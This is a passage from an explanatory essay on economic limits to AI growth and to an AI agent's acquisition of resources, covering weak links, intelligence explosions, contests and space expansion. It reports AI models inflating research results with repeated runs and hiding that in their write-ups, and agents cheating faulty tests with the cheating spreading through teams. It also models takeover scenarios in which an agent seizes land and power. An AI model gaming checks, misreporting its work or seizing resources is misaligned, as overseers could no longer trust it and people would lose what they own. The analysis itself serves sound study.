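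Most of the dispute is therefore about σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average in a review of studies on how well capital substitutes for labour, though some recent estimates are as high as 0.7. They also note that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, as one would expect if σ is below 1. In a 2021 paper on whether an economic singularity is approaching, William Nordhaus also treated substitution between information and conventional inputs as the key question. He concluded from several tests that no singularity was near.

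The longer historical record also fits this. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, notes that American income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. But none of those inventions could replace workers in nearly every task, so the record is weaker evidence about the effects of an invention that could.

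Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. In the March 2026 version of their paper, if machines keep improving as they have across American business, average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent above the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

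These results depend on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks industries had automated, and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's rate of automation was twice the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor argues that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

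### Where the freed workers go

The 20-fold ceiling assumes that nobody joins the people doing the last task. But automation has freed the workers who did the other 19 tasks. If all of them can learn the last one, it will have 20 times as many workers, and output could rise 400-fold.

Binder relies on workers moving in this way. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. The table has the same number, but the assumptions differ. Binder assumes that workers move and that more of one task can't make up for less of another at all, which corresponds to an elasticity near zero.

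| Elasticity σ | Largest rise in output if workers stay put | If they all move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | none | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 0.75 | 8,000-fold | 160,000-fold |

At one doubling a year, a 20-fold rise takes a little over four years. Binder expects that by then somebody will probably have automated the remaining tasks. This is the less certain part of the reply, because those tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate, and perhaps also the hardest to learn. But even if growth stopped after the 20-fold rise, an economy whose energy use had grown in proportion would be using some 400 terawatts.

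Binder also prefers to measure physical output instead of gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up output at market prices. In the 20-task economy, doubling the output of each automated task from 1,000 to 2,000 adds less than 1 per cent to total output, because by then those tasks account for only 2 per cent of spending. GDP would barely rise even though factories made twice as many machines. Binder argues that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built rather than its price. The same is true of resource acquisition, since the price of a factory's products doesn't change how much land it covers.

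It also matters which tasks stay hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring a renovated building. An agent that makes paperclips would need the wiring and perhaps the negotiation, but not the kindergarten class. Binder likewise considers AI's ability to replace doctors or babysitters irrelevant to industrial growth. If the services people want stay hard to automate, they could therefore hold back living standards for decades without slowing an agent's factories. Land and natural resources are a more serious constraint on such an agent, because its factories need them.

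### Ideas get harder to find

Binder's calculation assumes no new technology. Many forecasts of faster growth do rely on it, and in particular on AI systems that do research on AI. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

*Ȧ* = *δL*^λ *A*^(1−β).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *Ȧ* is how fast it rises, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

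Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *δL*^λ *A*^(−β), which falls as technology advances unless the number of researchers rises. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 24 per cent when the number of researchers is fixed. To keep the growth rate steady, a country would need 59 per cent more researchers for every doubling. In Jones's original account, population growth supplied the additional researchers.

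AI systems could supply them much faster. Let *A* now measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and let *C* be the computing power that a company devotes to research. If AI systems do all the work, their labour is *L* = *CA*, and the equation becomes

*Ȧ* = *δC*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β).

Better software now means more researchers, which offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With *C* fixed, growth speeds up if the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1, that is, if λ exceeds β. In the example the exponent is 1.2, so if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months, and the intervals shrink so quickly that *A* reaches infinity after 7.7 years. If β were 0.8 instead, the exponent would be 0.8, and each doubling would take 15 per cent longer than the one before.

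The equation treats labour as the only input that grows. If testing an idea requires a month of training on scarce chips, experiments limit progress, and a million more AI researchers may add little because they would have to wait for the chips. Ord also points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. The model is conservative in this respect, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

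### The time round the loop

As far as Ord knows, nobody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The question is how long growth would follow the curve. Forethought guessed that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings. In the example with an exponent of 1.2, AI systems would complete all 40 doublings 11 days before the curve reaches infinity, and the last doubling would have to take less than two days.

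Ord doubts that researchers, human or artificial, could ever work that fast. Improvements come from a feedback loop in which each AI system helps to build a better one. Ord calls the time each pass takes the generation time. It can be seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for better methods of training a new model, and decades for a new kind of chip-making machine.

Suppose each loop takes six months and adds the square of the current level, *A*, so that *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is still finite at every date because only a finite number of loops fit into any finite period. The continuous version of this rule, *Ȧ* = *A*², reaches infinity in finite time. Ord proves that with separate loops this happens only if *A* grows without bound and the loops shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit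 into a finite time. Loop lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink fast enough, since they add up to 2, but lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, since their sum has no limit.

The minimum time needed to develop each generation of machines sets the long-run rate of growth. In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, the machines would reach that minimum after about 46 months and then double in speed every month, which is still a roughly 4,000-fold increase each year.

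Ord discusses several possible limits on such growth. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system. Silicon chips and neural networks may each reach their limits far below what physics allows. The available training data may not contain what a system needs to learn, and the process could stall before reaching any of these limits. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI takes over the research, become a fast exponential once the generation time stops falling, and finally level off.

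A given amount of resources may also support only a limited amount of intelligence. Ord notes that the solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that growth beyond it would be slow. If a system that used many stars could be more intelligent than one that used a single star, an agent that had perfected its software could improve further only by expanding. Like the limit on computation per joule, this limit would give the agent a reason to acquire more resources.

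Measurements taken during an explosion might not show how growth would continue. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, the pattern would fit growth that never reaches infinity, but it could also continue upwards or soon flatten. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

### How well AI systems do research

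The feedback loop is not yet fully automatic. Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. In the human-designed method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and their reasoning logs show they knew this would inflate the results. GPT-5.6 Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method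 in training but still fell short of it, so they had trouble carrying out a known idea, not just thinking of a new one.

The test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye stress that these models do far better than those of a year earlier. The results also contrast with the AI proofs about the Riemann hypothesis and fluid motion. A proof checker catches a wrong step immediately, but researchers have to repeat a training run to learn whether an apparent improvement was luck. Ord suggests that AI systems might stop improving at tasks whose results nobody can check automatically.

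At AI companies, AI systems do much of the work but seldom direct it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, while agents rarely did high-level planning. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (November 2026) reports that AI systems write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge the results. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models averaged 65 per cent on Epoch AI's own work, which includes planning research projects.

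Other evidence suggests more independence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly vague instruction. The article also cites Anthropic's statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its incremental research. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

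If people need a tenth of the total research time to choose directions and judge results, and that work can't be shortened, automating everything else makes research at most ten times as fast. The human work would be a weak link in Jones and Tonetti's sense, but this limit would not make the process safe. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into each year, would already bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

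### Total output and one agent's share

A cap on total output does not cap one agent's share. Even if pessimists are right that total output can never exceed 20 times today's, an agent that started with a thousandth of today's economy could still grow 20,000-fold. If total output never grew, nine doublings would still give the agent just over half of it.

In an economy that doubles, an agent can double its holdings while everyone else keeps what they have, but once the economy stops growing, it can gain only at others' expense. By limiting growth, the bottlenecks that economists describe could therefore make conflict over resources worse.

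Weak links also affect who gets the income. In the 20-task economy, the last task eventually takes 98 per cent of all spending. People benefit from this while only they can do the task, because an agent that needs it done has a reason to pay them, or at least to keep them alive. That reason disappears once machines can do the task. If the scarce input is a mine or a chip factory, its owner collects the income, so an agent has more to gain from controlling that site than from adding to inputs that are already plentiful.

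An agent that controls a weak link can also use it to do harm. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its risks forward, because damage to one link can be very costly. One of Jones's examples is a bad actor who uses AI to hack the financial system. An agent that could do the same would have power over everyone who depends on that system, even if the system made up only a small share of total output.

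### Buying and taking

Scarcity limits how much a buyer acquires by raising prices. Suppose a valley has 100 plots, each with a different owner. The first owner would sell for $1,000, the second for $2,000, and so on up to $100,000, because some have better uses for their land than others. Each plot is worth $40,000 to an agent that makes paperclips, no matter how many it already owns.

If the agent must offer everyone the same price, it can get 20 plots by offering $20,000 each. It pays $400,000 for land worth $800,000 to it and gains $400,000. To get a twenty-first plot, it would have to pay $21,000 for every plot, and its total gain would fall to $399,000. It therefore stops at 20, even though it has a linear goal and would like the whole valley. It doesn't have to care about the owners to stop there, because the price already reflects what the land is worth to them.

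Now suppose the agent can seize any plot at a cost of $5,000 in equipment and risk, and pays the owner nothing. It takes all 100 and gains $3.5 million, while the owners lose land worth $5.05 million to them. The last owner loses $100,000 while the agent gains $35,000, which could never happen in a voluntary sale. Only the cost of seizing the land now restrains the agent, and that cost depends on who can resist. The owners' losses affect its decision only where owners who value their land more also fight harder to keep it.

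If scarcity makes copper ten times as expensive, an agent that buys copper has a reason to use less, but an agent that steals it has a reason to steal more. Each stolen tonne saves the agent ten times as much money or sells for ten times the price. A forecast that rising prices will slow an industrial boom therefore applies to agents that have to pay.

Even a market protects only people who own something or can afford to bid. Binder expects investors in an early boom to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would push up the prices of physical goods. If a farmer rents a plot and the owner sells it to the paperclip maker, the owner gets $20,000 and the farmer has to leave. Some resources, such as the Earth's limited capacity to radiate heat, also have no owner who could refuse to sell. An agent could pay in full for all its land, panels and steel and still overheat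 the planet with its waste heat, without paying anyone for the damage.

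## The costs of fighting rivals and controlling subordinates

The agent in the valley could seize any plot for $5,000 because the owners did nothing to prepare. An owner who expects an attack will spend money on defence, which raises the cost of attacking, and the attacker may respond by spending more. An agent that wins may need helpers to hold and run what it took, and it then has to keep control of them. The costs of fighting and of controlling helpers both reduce the net gain from acquisition, and the second might even give an agent a reason not to seek power.

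### What rivals spend on a prize

Economists usually model fights over property with a contest that Gordon Tullock introduced. Several contestants want a prize worth *V*. Each spends as much as it likes, loses what it spent whether it wins or not, and wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, applies this model to lawsuits, lobbying and wars. If contestant *i* spends *Gᵢ* and all contestants together spend *G*, its expected net gain is

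(*Gᵢ*/*G*)*V* − *Gᵢ*.

Spending one more unit raises its chance of winning by about (*G* − *Gᵢ*)/*G*², so it stops when *V*(*G* − *Gᵢ*)/*G*² = 1. If *n* equal contestants all reason this way, *G* is *n* times *Gᵢ*, and each spends

*Gᵢ* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

Together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. The table shows what happens when they fight over an ore deposit worth 1,000 clips.

| Contestants | Each spends | All spend together | Each wins on average | Net gain of each |
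|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 990 | 10 | 0.1 |

Ten contestants spend a total of 900 clips to decide who gets 1,000. If they drew lots instead, each would gain 100 clips on average instead of 10. But each contestant is already doing the best it can given what the others spend, so none can gain by cutting its spending alone. With two contestants, one that spent nothing would certainly lose the prize, and its expected gain would fall from 250 clips to zero. An agreement to spend nothing would be fragile, because a contestant that secretly spent a single clip would win the whole prize.

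How much the contestants waste depends on how decisive spending is. In a more general version of the contest, the chance of winning depends on each contestant's spending raised to a power ε. At ε = 0.5, luck matters more, and two rivals spend only 250 clips between them. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that two rivals spend the entire prize once ε reaches 2, and ten rivals do so at about 1.11. Equally matched agents that could turn a slight lead into near-certain victory would therefore gain nothing on average from fighting. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected spending in wars made up of several battles stays below the value of the prize, but its upper limit on that spending approaches the full value as the shortest possible war gets longer.

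Agents can also do productive work instead of fighting. In the basic model, if that work would earn each of them ρ clips, they keep joining the contest until there are √(*V*/ρ) contestants, because at that point fighting earns no more than working. When work earns 10 clips, ten agents fight over the deposit. When it earns 2.5 clips, 20 agents do, and they use up 950 of the 1,000 clips. If productive work yields less once an economy stops growing, that is another reason to expect more conflict then.

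There is little evidence about how AI systems would behave in such contests. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, and finds that none uses Tullock's contest. It also describes a study where language models in a simulated market kept prices above the level that theory predicts for competitors. AI rivals might similarly learn to avoid ruinous spending. But companies that set prices every week can punish a competitor for undercutting them, while the loser of a fight for control may never get another chance.

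### When trade beats seizure

Two rivals that could enforce an agreement would both gain by dividing the deposit instead of fighting over it. Each rival's share would depend on what it could expect to get from a fight. Corchón's formulas allow one contestant to use fewer resources than the other for the same fighting effort. They give the following results for the same deposit of 1,000 clips.

| Rival's cost of fighting, as a multiple of the agent's | Agent's net gain from fighting | Rival's net gain from fighting | Most the agent would give up to avoid a fight |
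|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 750 |
| 4 | 640 | 40 | 360 |
| 9 | 810 | 10 | 190 |
| 99 | 980 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 999 | 998 | 0.001 | 2 |

An agent with a fourfold advantage would refuse an even split, because it expects 640 clips from fighting. It would accept a split of 700 to 300, and so would its rival. In this model, the agent prefers a fight to an even split once its advantage exceeds 1 + √2, or about 2.4. With a 99-fold advantage, it would give up at most 20 clips to avoid a fight.

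Corchón shows that if two equally matched rivals are fighting and a third party's costs are at least twice theirs, the third party does best to spend nothing, and so gets nothing. People could be in this position between two powerful AI systems.

Some writers are more optimistic about trade. Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, argues that moral codes spread because societies that follow them prosper, even when a rule goes against an individual's interest. Groups that can unite under one code gain from trade and greater security, so there is pressure to include outsiders. In a later talk, Hall used Robert Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments between computer programs to argue that a self-interested AI might choose to be moral. In any single round, a player does better by cheating, but two players who cooperate do better than two who cheat. Over many generations, cooperative programs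 took over. Hall suggests that an AI that understood this could look for partners slightly nicer than average and publish the code of its utility function to show that it was trustworthy. Waser held that trade and cooperation are convergent instrumental goals.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an indifferent agent will do whatever gets it the most resources. They accept that this may be trade, but only while the machine is not much more powerful than the whole human race. Hall's own account has a similar condition, since the pressure to include outsiders operates where competition for resources is not too great, and the nicer programs get "eaten alive" in a population that has not yet learned to cooperate.

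A common argument for trade with a superior agent is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The blog post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used to make one.

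If the person makes 100 videos a day, trade saves the AI 1,000 joules a day, enough for 50 more videos. Seizing the person's energy would give it enough for 50,000 more. If the AI lost only the trade when an attempt failed, trying would be worthwhile whenever the chance of success was above one in a thousand. The post's suggested threshold of one in fifty thousand is lower than these figures support. Comparative advantage explains why the AI would rather trade with the person than ignore them, but not why it would rather trade than steal.

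The AI might still hold back if it had suitable motives or expected to lose more by trying, just as an agent might spare the Earth. The post also explains that countries seldom invade their trading partners because most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would need time and effort to rebuild. An agent that wanted only land or energy would not need to rebuild these.

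### Would a paperclip maker build an agent stronger than itself?

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the difficulty of controlling helpers could stop an AI from seizing power at all. Gans starts from the "jungle", an economic model by Piccione and Rubinstein in which nobody trades. A stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns without using up any resources, and the weak can't form alliances. The economy is in equilibrium when no agent could gain by taking more from anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every person and always has a use for more, it owns everything in the only equilibrium. An AI with a goal that limited resources can fully satisfy may leave something for others.

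A new AI wouldn't begin with that strength, so Gans next makes power something it has to pay for. Imagine people lined up from the weakest, at *s* = 0, to the strongest, at *s* = 1. Let *f*(*s*) be what the person at *s* owns, and let *c*(*y*) be the cost of becoming strong enough to rob everyone below *y*. The AI chooses *y* to maximise

∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*).

Proposition 2 gives conditions under which the AI takes everything. The simplest is that *f*(*s*) exceeds *c′*(*s*) for every *s*, meaning each person owns more than the extra cost of becoming able to rob them. The AI also takes everything if the marginal cost of power rises at least as fast as people's holdings do and the strongest person is still worth robbing.

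If people own 1,000 tonnes of steel in total, spread evenly, and *c*(*y*) is 400*y*² tonnes, the marginal cost never exceeds 800, which is below the marginal gain of 1,000. The AI therefore robs everyone and nets 600 tonnes. If *c*(*y*) is 1,000*y*², it robs only the weaker half, spending 250 tonnes to get 500, because robbing everyone would leave it with no net gain.

Gans adds that the AI must supply the resources for each step from what it has already taken. Suppose the strong own most of the steel, with *f*(*s*) = 3,000*s*², and *c*(*y*) = 900*y*². Robbing everyone would net 100 tonnes. But robbing the weakest 30 per cent would use up 81 tonnes and yield only 27, so an AI with no steel of its own could never get started. Philosophers usually assume that an AI would solve this problem by persuading people or trading with them.

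The people in this model don't respond to the threat. In Tullock's contest they would spend on defence as the AI grew stronger, so *c*(*y*) would rise. Proposition 2 therefore applies better to an agent that takes its victims by surprise than to one in an open arms race.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, because specialists learn faster. He also assumes that becoming more powerful requires the abilities of a specialist in accumulating power. A paperclip-making AI with no power of its own would therefore have to switch on a second AI whose goal is power.

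A paperclip maker that builds a specialist AI is in the same position as people who build an AI. The specialist has different interests, wants more resources than the paperclip maker holds, and will be stronger. It would take the paperclip maker's steel and use it to get more power, so the paperclip maker would make no clips, when it could have made at least some without the specialist. Proposition 3 states that no AI of this kind will switch on a power-seeking one. It will still build research AIs, since they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. These research AIs won't build a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason.

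In Gans's model, the paperclip maker then gets resources only through voluntary trade. Such trade can still harm people who take no part in it, like the farmer whose landlord sold to the paperclip maker, so the conclusion that the paperclip maker's existence can't make people worse off is too strong. Ely and Szentes (2024) give a more general warning in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, competing firms use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI, and machines that distort production in favour of machines can displace machines that produce efficiently. Unless the AI systems are perfectly transparent, the only stable outcome under competition reduces consumption to catastrophic levels, even if no machine seizes anything by force.

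### Testing Gans's assumptions

An AI may be able to learn the skills needed to gain power without specializing in them. Planning, persuading people and finding flaws in software are all useful for ordinary work, so an AI built for research could learn enough to seize resources without anyone giving it the goal of gaining power.

The assumption that self-improvement requires a separate agent with a different goal is weaker. Gans considers whether the paperclip maker could build a specialist whose only goal is to hand over resources. But the specialist could never be sure it had finished. If there were some chance that the paperclip maker would need it again, it would not switch itself off, and if there were some chance that it would need more power, it would keep accumulating power with steel that could have become clips. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its paperclips has a similar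 problem, and in both cases the extra effort might be small. A paperclip maker could accept losing a tenth of its steel to an overcautious specialist if the specialist brought in a hundred times as much.

The paperclip maker could also copy itself. The copy would have the same goal, so there would be no conflict of interest and no control problem in Gans's sense. Exact copies are easy to make because AI systems are software, and a thousand copies with more computers might be able to take what one could not. Improving on the original is harder, because if the paperclip maker has to train a new system and can't check its goals, that system could want something else. Gans's argument is therefore most convincing for AIs that can gain power only by training successors they don't understand.

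Even then, the argument needs the loss of control to be very likely. Suppose the paperclip maker can make 1,000 clips by itself, a million if a successor obeys it, and none if the successor rebels. With a linear goal, it should switch the successor on if the chance of obedience is above one in a thousand. An agent with a saturating goal that 1,000 clips would nearly satisfy should refuse. Restraint also no longer protects the paperclip maker if another company is about to switch on a power-seeking AI, because it may then lose its steel whatever it does.

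Gans acknowledges that the result depends on self-improvement producing a different entity. If a single AI can improve itself while committing its later self to the original goal, it no longer has to hand power to anyone else. Proposition 2 applies again, and the AI takes everything whenever the costs allow it. Gans leaves open whether such an AI is possible and presents the paper as "not so much a call for complacency" as a list of conditions that would give some assurance if true.

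### How large can an organisation get?

Even an agent with loyal helpers must tell them what to do. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy each piece of work on the market. He argued that markets are costly to use because buyers have to find a supplier, agree a price and write a contract. A manager can avoid much of this by giving orders. But organising gets harder as a firm grows, so the firm expands only until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it from someone else.

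In 1967, Oliver Williamson modelled how orders lose some of their intended effect at every level of management. If each layer preserves 90 per cent of what the layer above intended, 66 per cent of the work serves the aims of the person at the top after four layers, and only 53 per cent after six.

If a worker costs 60 per cent of what a perfectly directed worker would produce, and we ignore the cost of managers, the organisation does best with four layers and 10,000 workers. With a fifth layer, only 59 per cent of the work would be useful, which is less than the workers cost. Workers would be cheaper if software did the work, and at a cost of 10 per cent the best size rises to 21 layers and 10²¹ workers. If better communication let each layer preserve 99 per cent instead of 90, the organisation could have 50 layers even with workers at the original cost. It would run out of computers long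 before it reached either size, so loss of control may not limit an organisation with cheap or reliable workers.

Workers who are copies of one agent would remove some of the usual costs of management, since only one would need training and each could predict fairly well what the others would do. They might also avoid the free-rider problem that Corchón describes in contests between groups, where members share the prize and so each tries to leave the effort to others. Copies that want as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, gain nothing by leaving the work to each other, but copies that each want to make the most paperclips themselves would be rivals despite having the same code.

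Other costs would remain. Copies in different factories see different things and have to report them, which becomes slow over astronomical distances. Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, so if one misreads an order, a copy supervising it may misread it too.

Coase's limit applies to the size of a firm, not to everything its owner can acquire. A company that finds it cheaper to buy parts than to make them can still increase its sales and acquire more land. AI could raise or lower the limit, because software that makes a large company easier to manage may also make contracts between small companies easier to negotiate.

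### What teams of AI agents gain and lose

Experiments have begun to measure these costs in teams of language models. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends comparing the benefit of each extra agent with its cost, which applies the marginal rule to staff. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons for teams of up to four agents. They tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, all with the same tools and instructions, and gave teams no more total computation than a single agent.

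In one structure, the agents worked independently. In others, they took direction from a coordinator, discussed the work with each other, or did both. The table compares a single agent with the best and worst of these structures.

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
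| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because its parts can be done separately. One agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings. In *Minecraft*, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting agent's work was necessary.

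Teams did about as well as single agents on average across all the tasks. To match a single agent's performance, they used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. However, some teams improved on a single agent's 63 per cent at office work, and most of the predictive power of the researchers' model comes from other factors. By one measure of wasted work, independent agents amplified errors 17-fold, and adding a coordinator reduced the amplification to about fourfold. The teams' final failure rates differed much less, at 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

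These results apply more to dividing a fixed amount of computing power than to acquiring more of it. An agent that took over a second data centre could add copies of itself and still give each one as much computation as before, so it might gain from a larger team even on tasks where the teams in the experiment lost. Four agents are also too few to test the effects of several layers of management.

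Teams can also lose control when workers copy each other's bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents could report the fault, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

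In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers that saw the cheats later cheated too. A supervisor may therefore have to hide bad work from other workers as well as reject it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same model, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network had instructions to cheat. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Using copies of one model did not stop cheating from spreading, and every agent shared the model's weaknesses.

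The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. An agent that could fill its organisation with such workers would need fewer supervisors and could direct a larger workforce at the same cost.

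## Expansion into space and the argument for waiting

An agent's orders and spacecraft cannot travel faster than light. This hardly matters on Earth, but beyond the Solar System it limits how fast the agent can grow, how closely it can control what it owns, and how much it can ever reach.

### Growth at a fixed top speed

Suppose an agent sends probes in every direction at speed *v*, and they build industry wherever they land. After *t* years they have reached everything within a distance *vt*, a sphere with a volume of (4/3)π(*vt*)³. The growth rate of this volume is 3/*t*, so it keeps falling. The volume doubles whenever elapsed time increases by 26 per cent, which takes 26 years starting from year 100 and 2,600 years starting from year 10,000.

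Near the Sun there are about four stars per 1,000 cubic light years. At half the speed of light, the probes could reach about 2,100 stars within a century and 2 million within a millennium. The next ten years would add only 3 per cent, while an economy that doubled every year would need 1,024 times as many stars over the same decade. Growth slows further once the sphere is wider than the Milky Way's disc is thick (roughly 1,000 light years), because the number of stars then rises only as the square of time. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) explains that colonisation can't stay exponential because every colony takes up space.

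An economy that doubles every year would slow abruptly. After 44 doublings it would be using the Sun's whole energy output. The next doubling would require a second star like the Sun, and the nearest is in Alpha Centauri, almost nine years away at half the speed of light.

### Orders that take years to arrive

Signals travel at the speed of light, so the delay in years equals the distance in light years. The last figure in the table comes from *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), which considers a civilisation that fills a supercluster of galaxies.

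| Distance | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| Sun to Earth | 8 minutes |
| Across Neptune's orbit | 8 hours |
| Earth to Alpha Centauri | 4.4 years |
| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 years |
| Across a supercluster | 326 million years |

Within the Solar System, an agent could still approve major decisions from one place, though its machines would have to handle anything urgent themselves. This wouldn't work between stars, because a colony at Alpha Centauri that doubled its industry every year would grow more than 400-fold between sending a report and receiving instructions. The agent would therefore have to control the colony by giving it the right goals before launch. Sandberg and colleagues think decisions made before launch could last even after the colonies lost contact, especially if the decisions were self-enforcing.

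Over the largest distances, contact ends altogether. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves the Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.6 billion light years. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats this distance, *R*ₘₐₓ, as a budget. A probe that travels a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of light speed uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, and a signal home uses up another *R*. A colony can therefore report back only if

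*R*/*v* + *R* ≤ *R*ₘₐₓ, so *R* ≤ *vR*ₘₐₓ/(1 + *v*).

The probes can travel as far as *vR*ₘₐₓ, so the share of the colonised volume from which a message can ever reach home is 1/(1 + *v*)³. That share is 30 per cent at half the speed of light and falls towards one eighth as probes approach light speed.

Bostrom's agent gathers distant matter only to serve its home planet. As Olson points out, colonies that can never send anything home are worth nothing to such an agent, so it should stop expanding at the distance where returns become impossible. That distance is still billions of light years. An agent that values paperclips wherever they are has no reason to stop there, because paperclips it never learns about still count toward its goal.

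Bringing matter home is harder than sending messages. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that even if colonists travelled at the speed of light and converted matter into thrust with perfect efficiency, only 7.7 per cent of the reachable mass would reach home, because the rest would be used for propulsion. That would still be about 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster.

### What each year of delay costs

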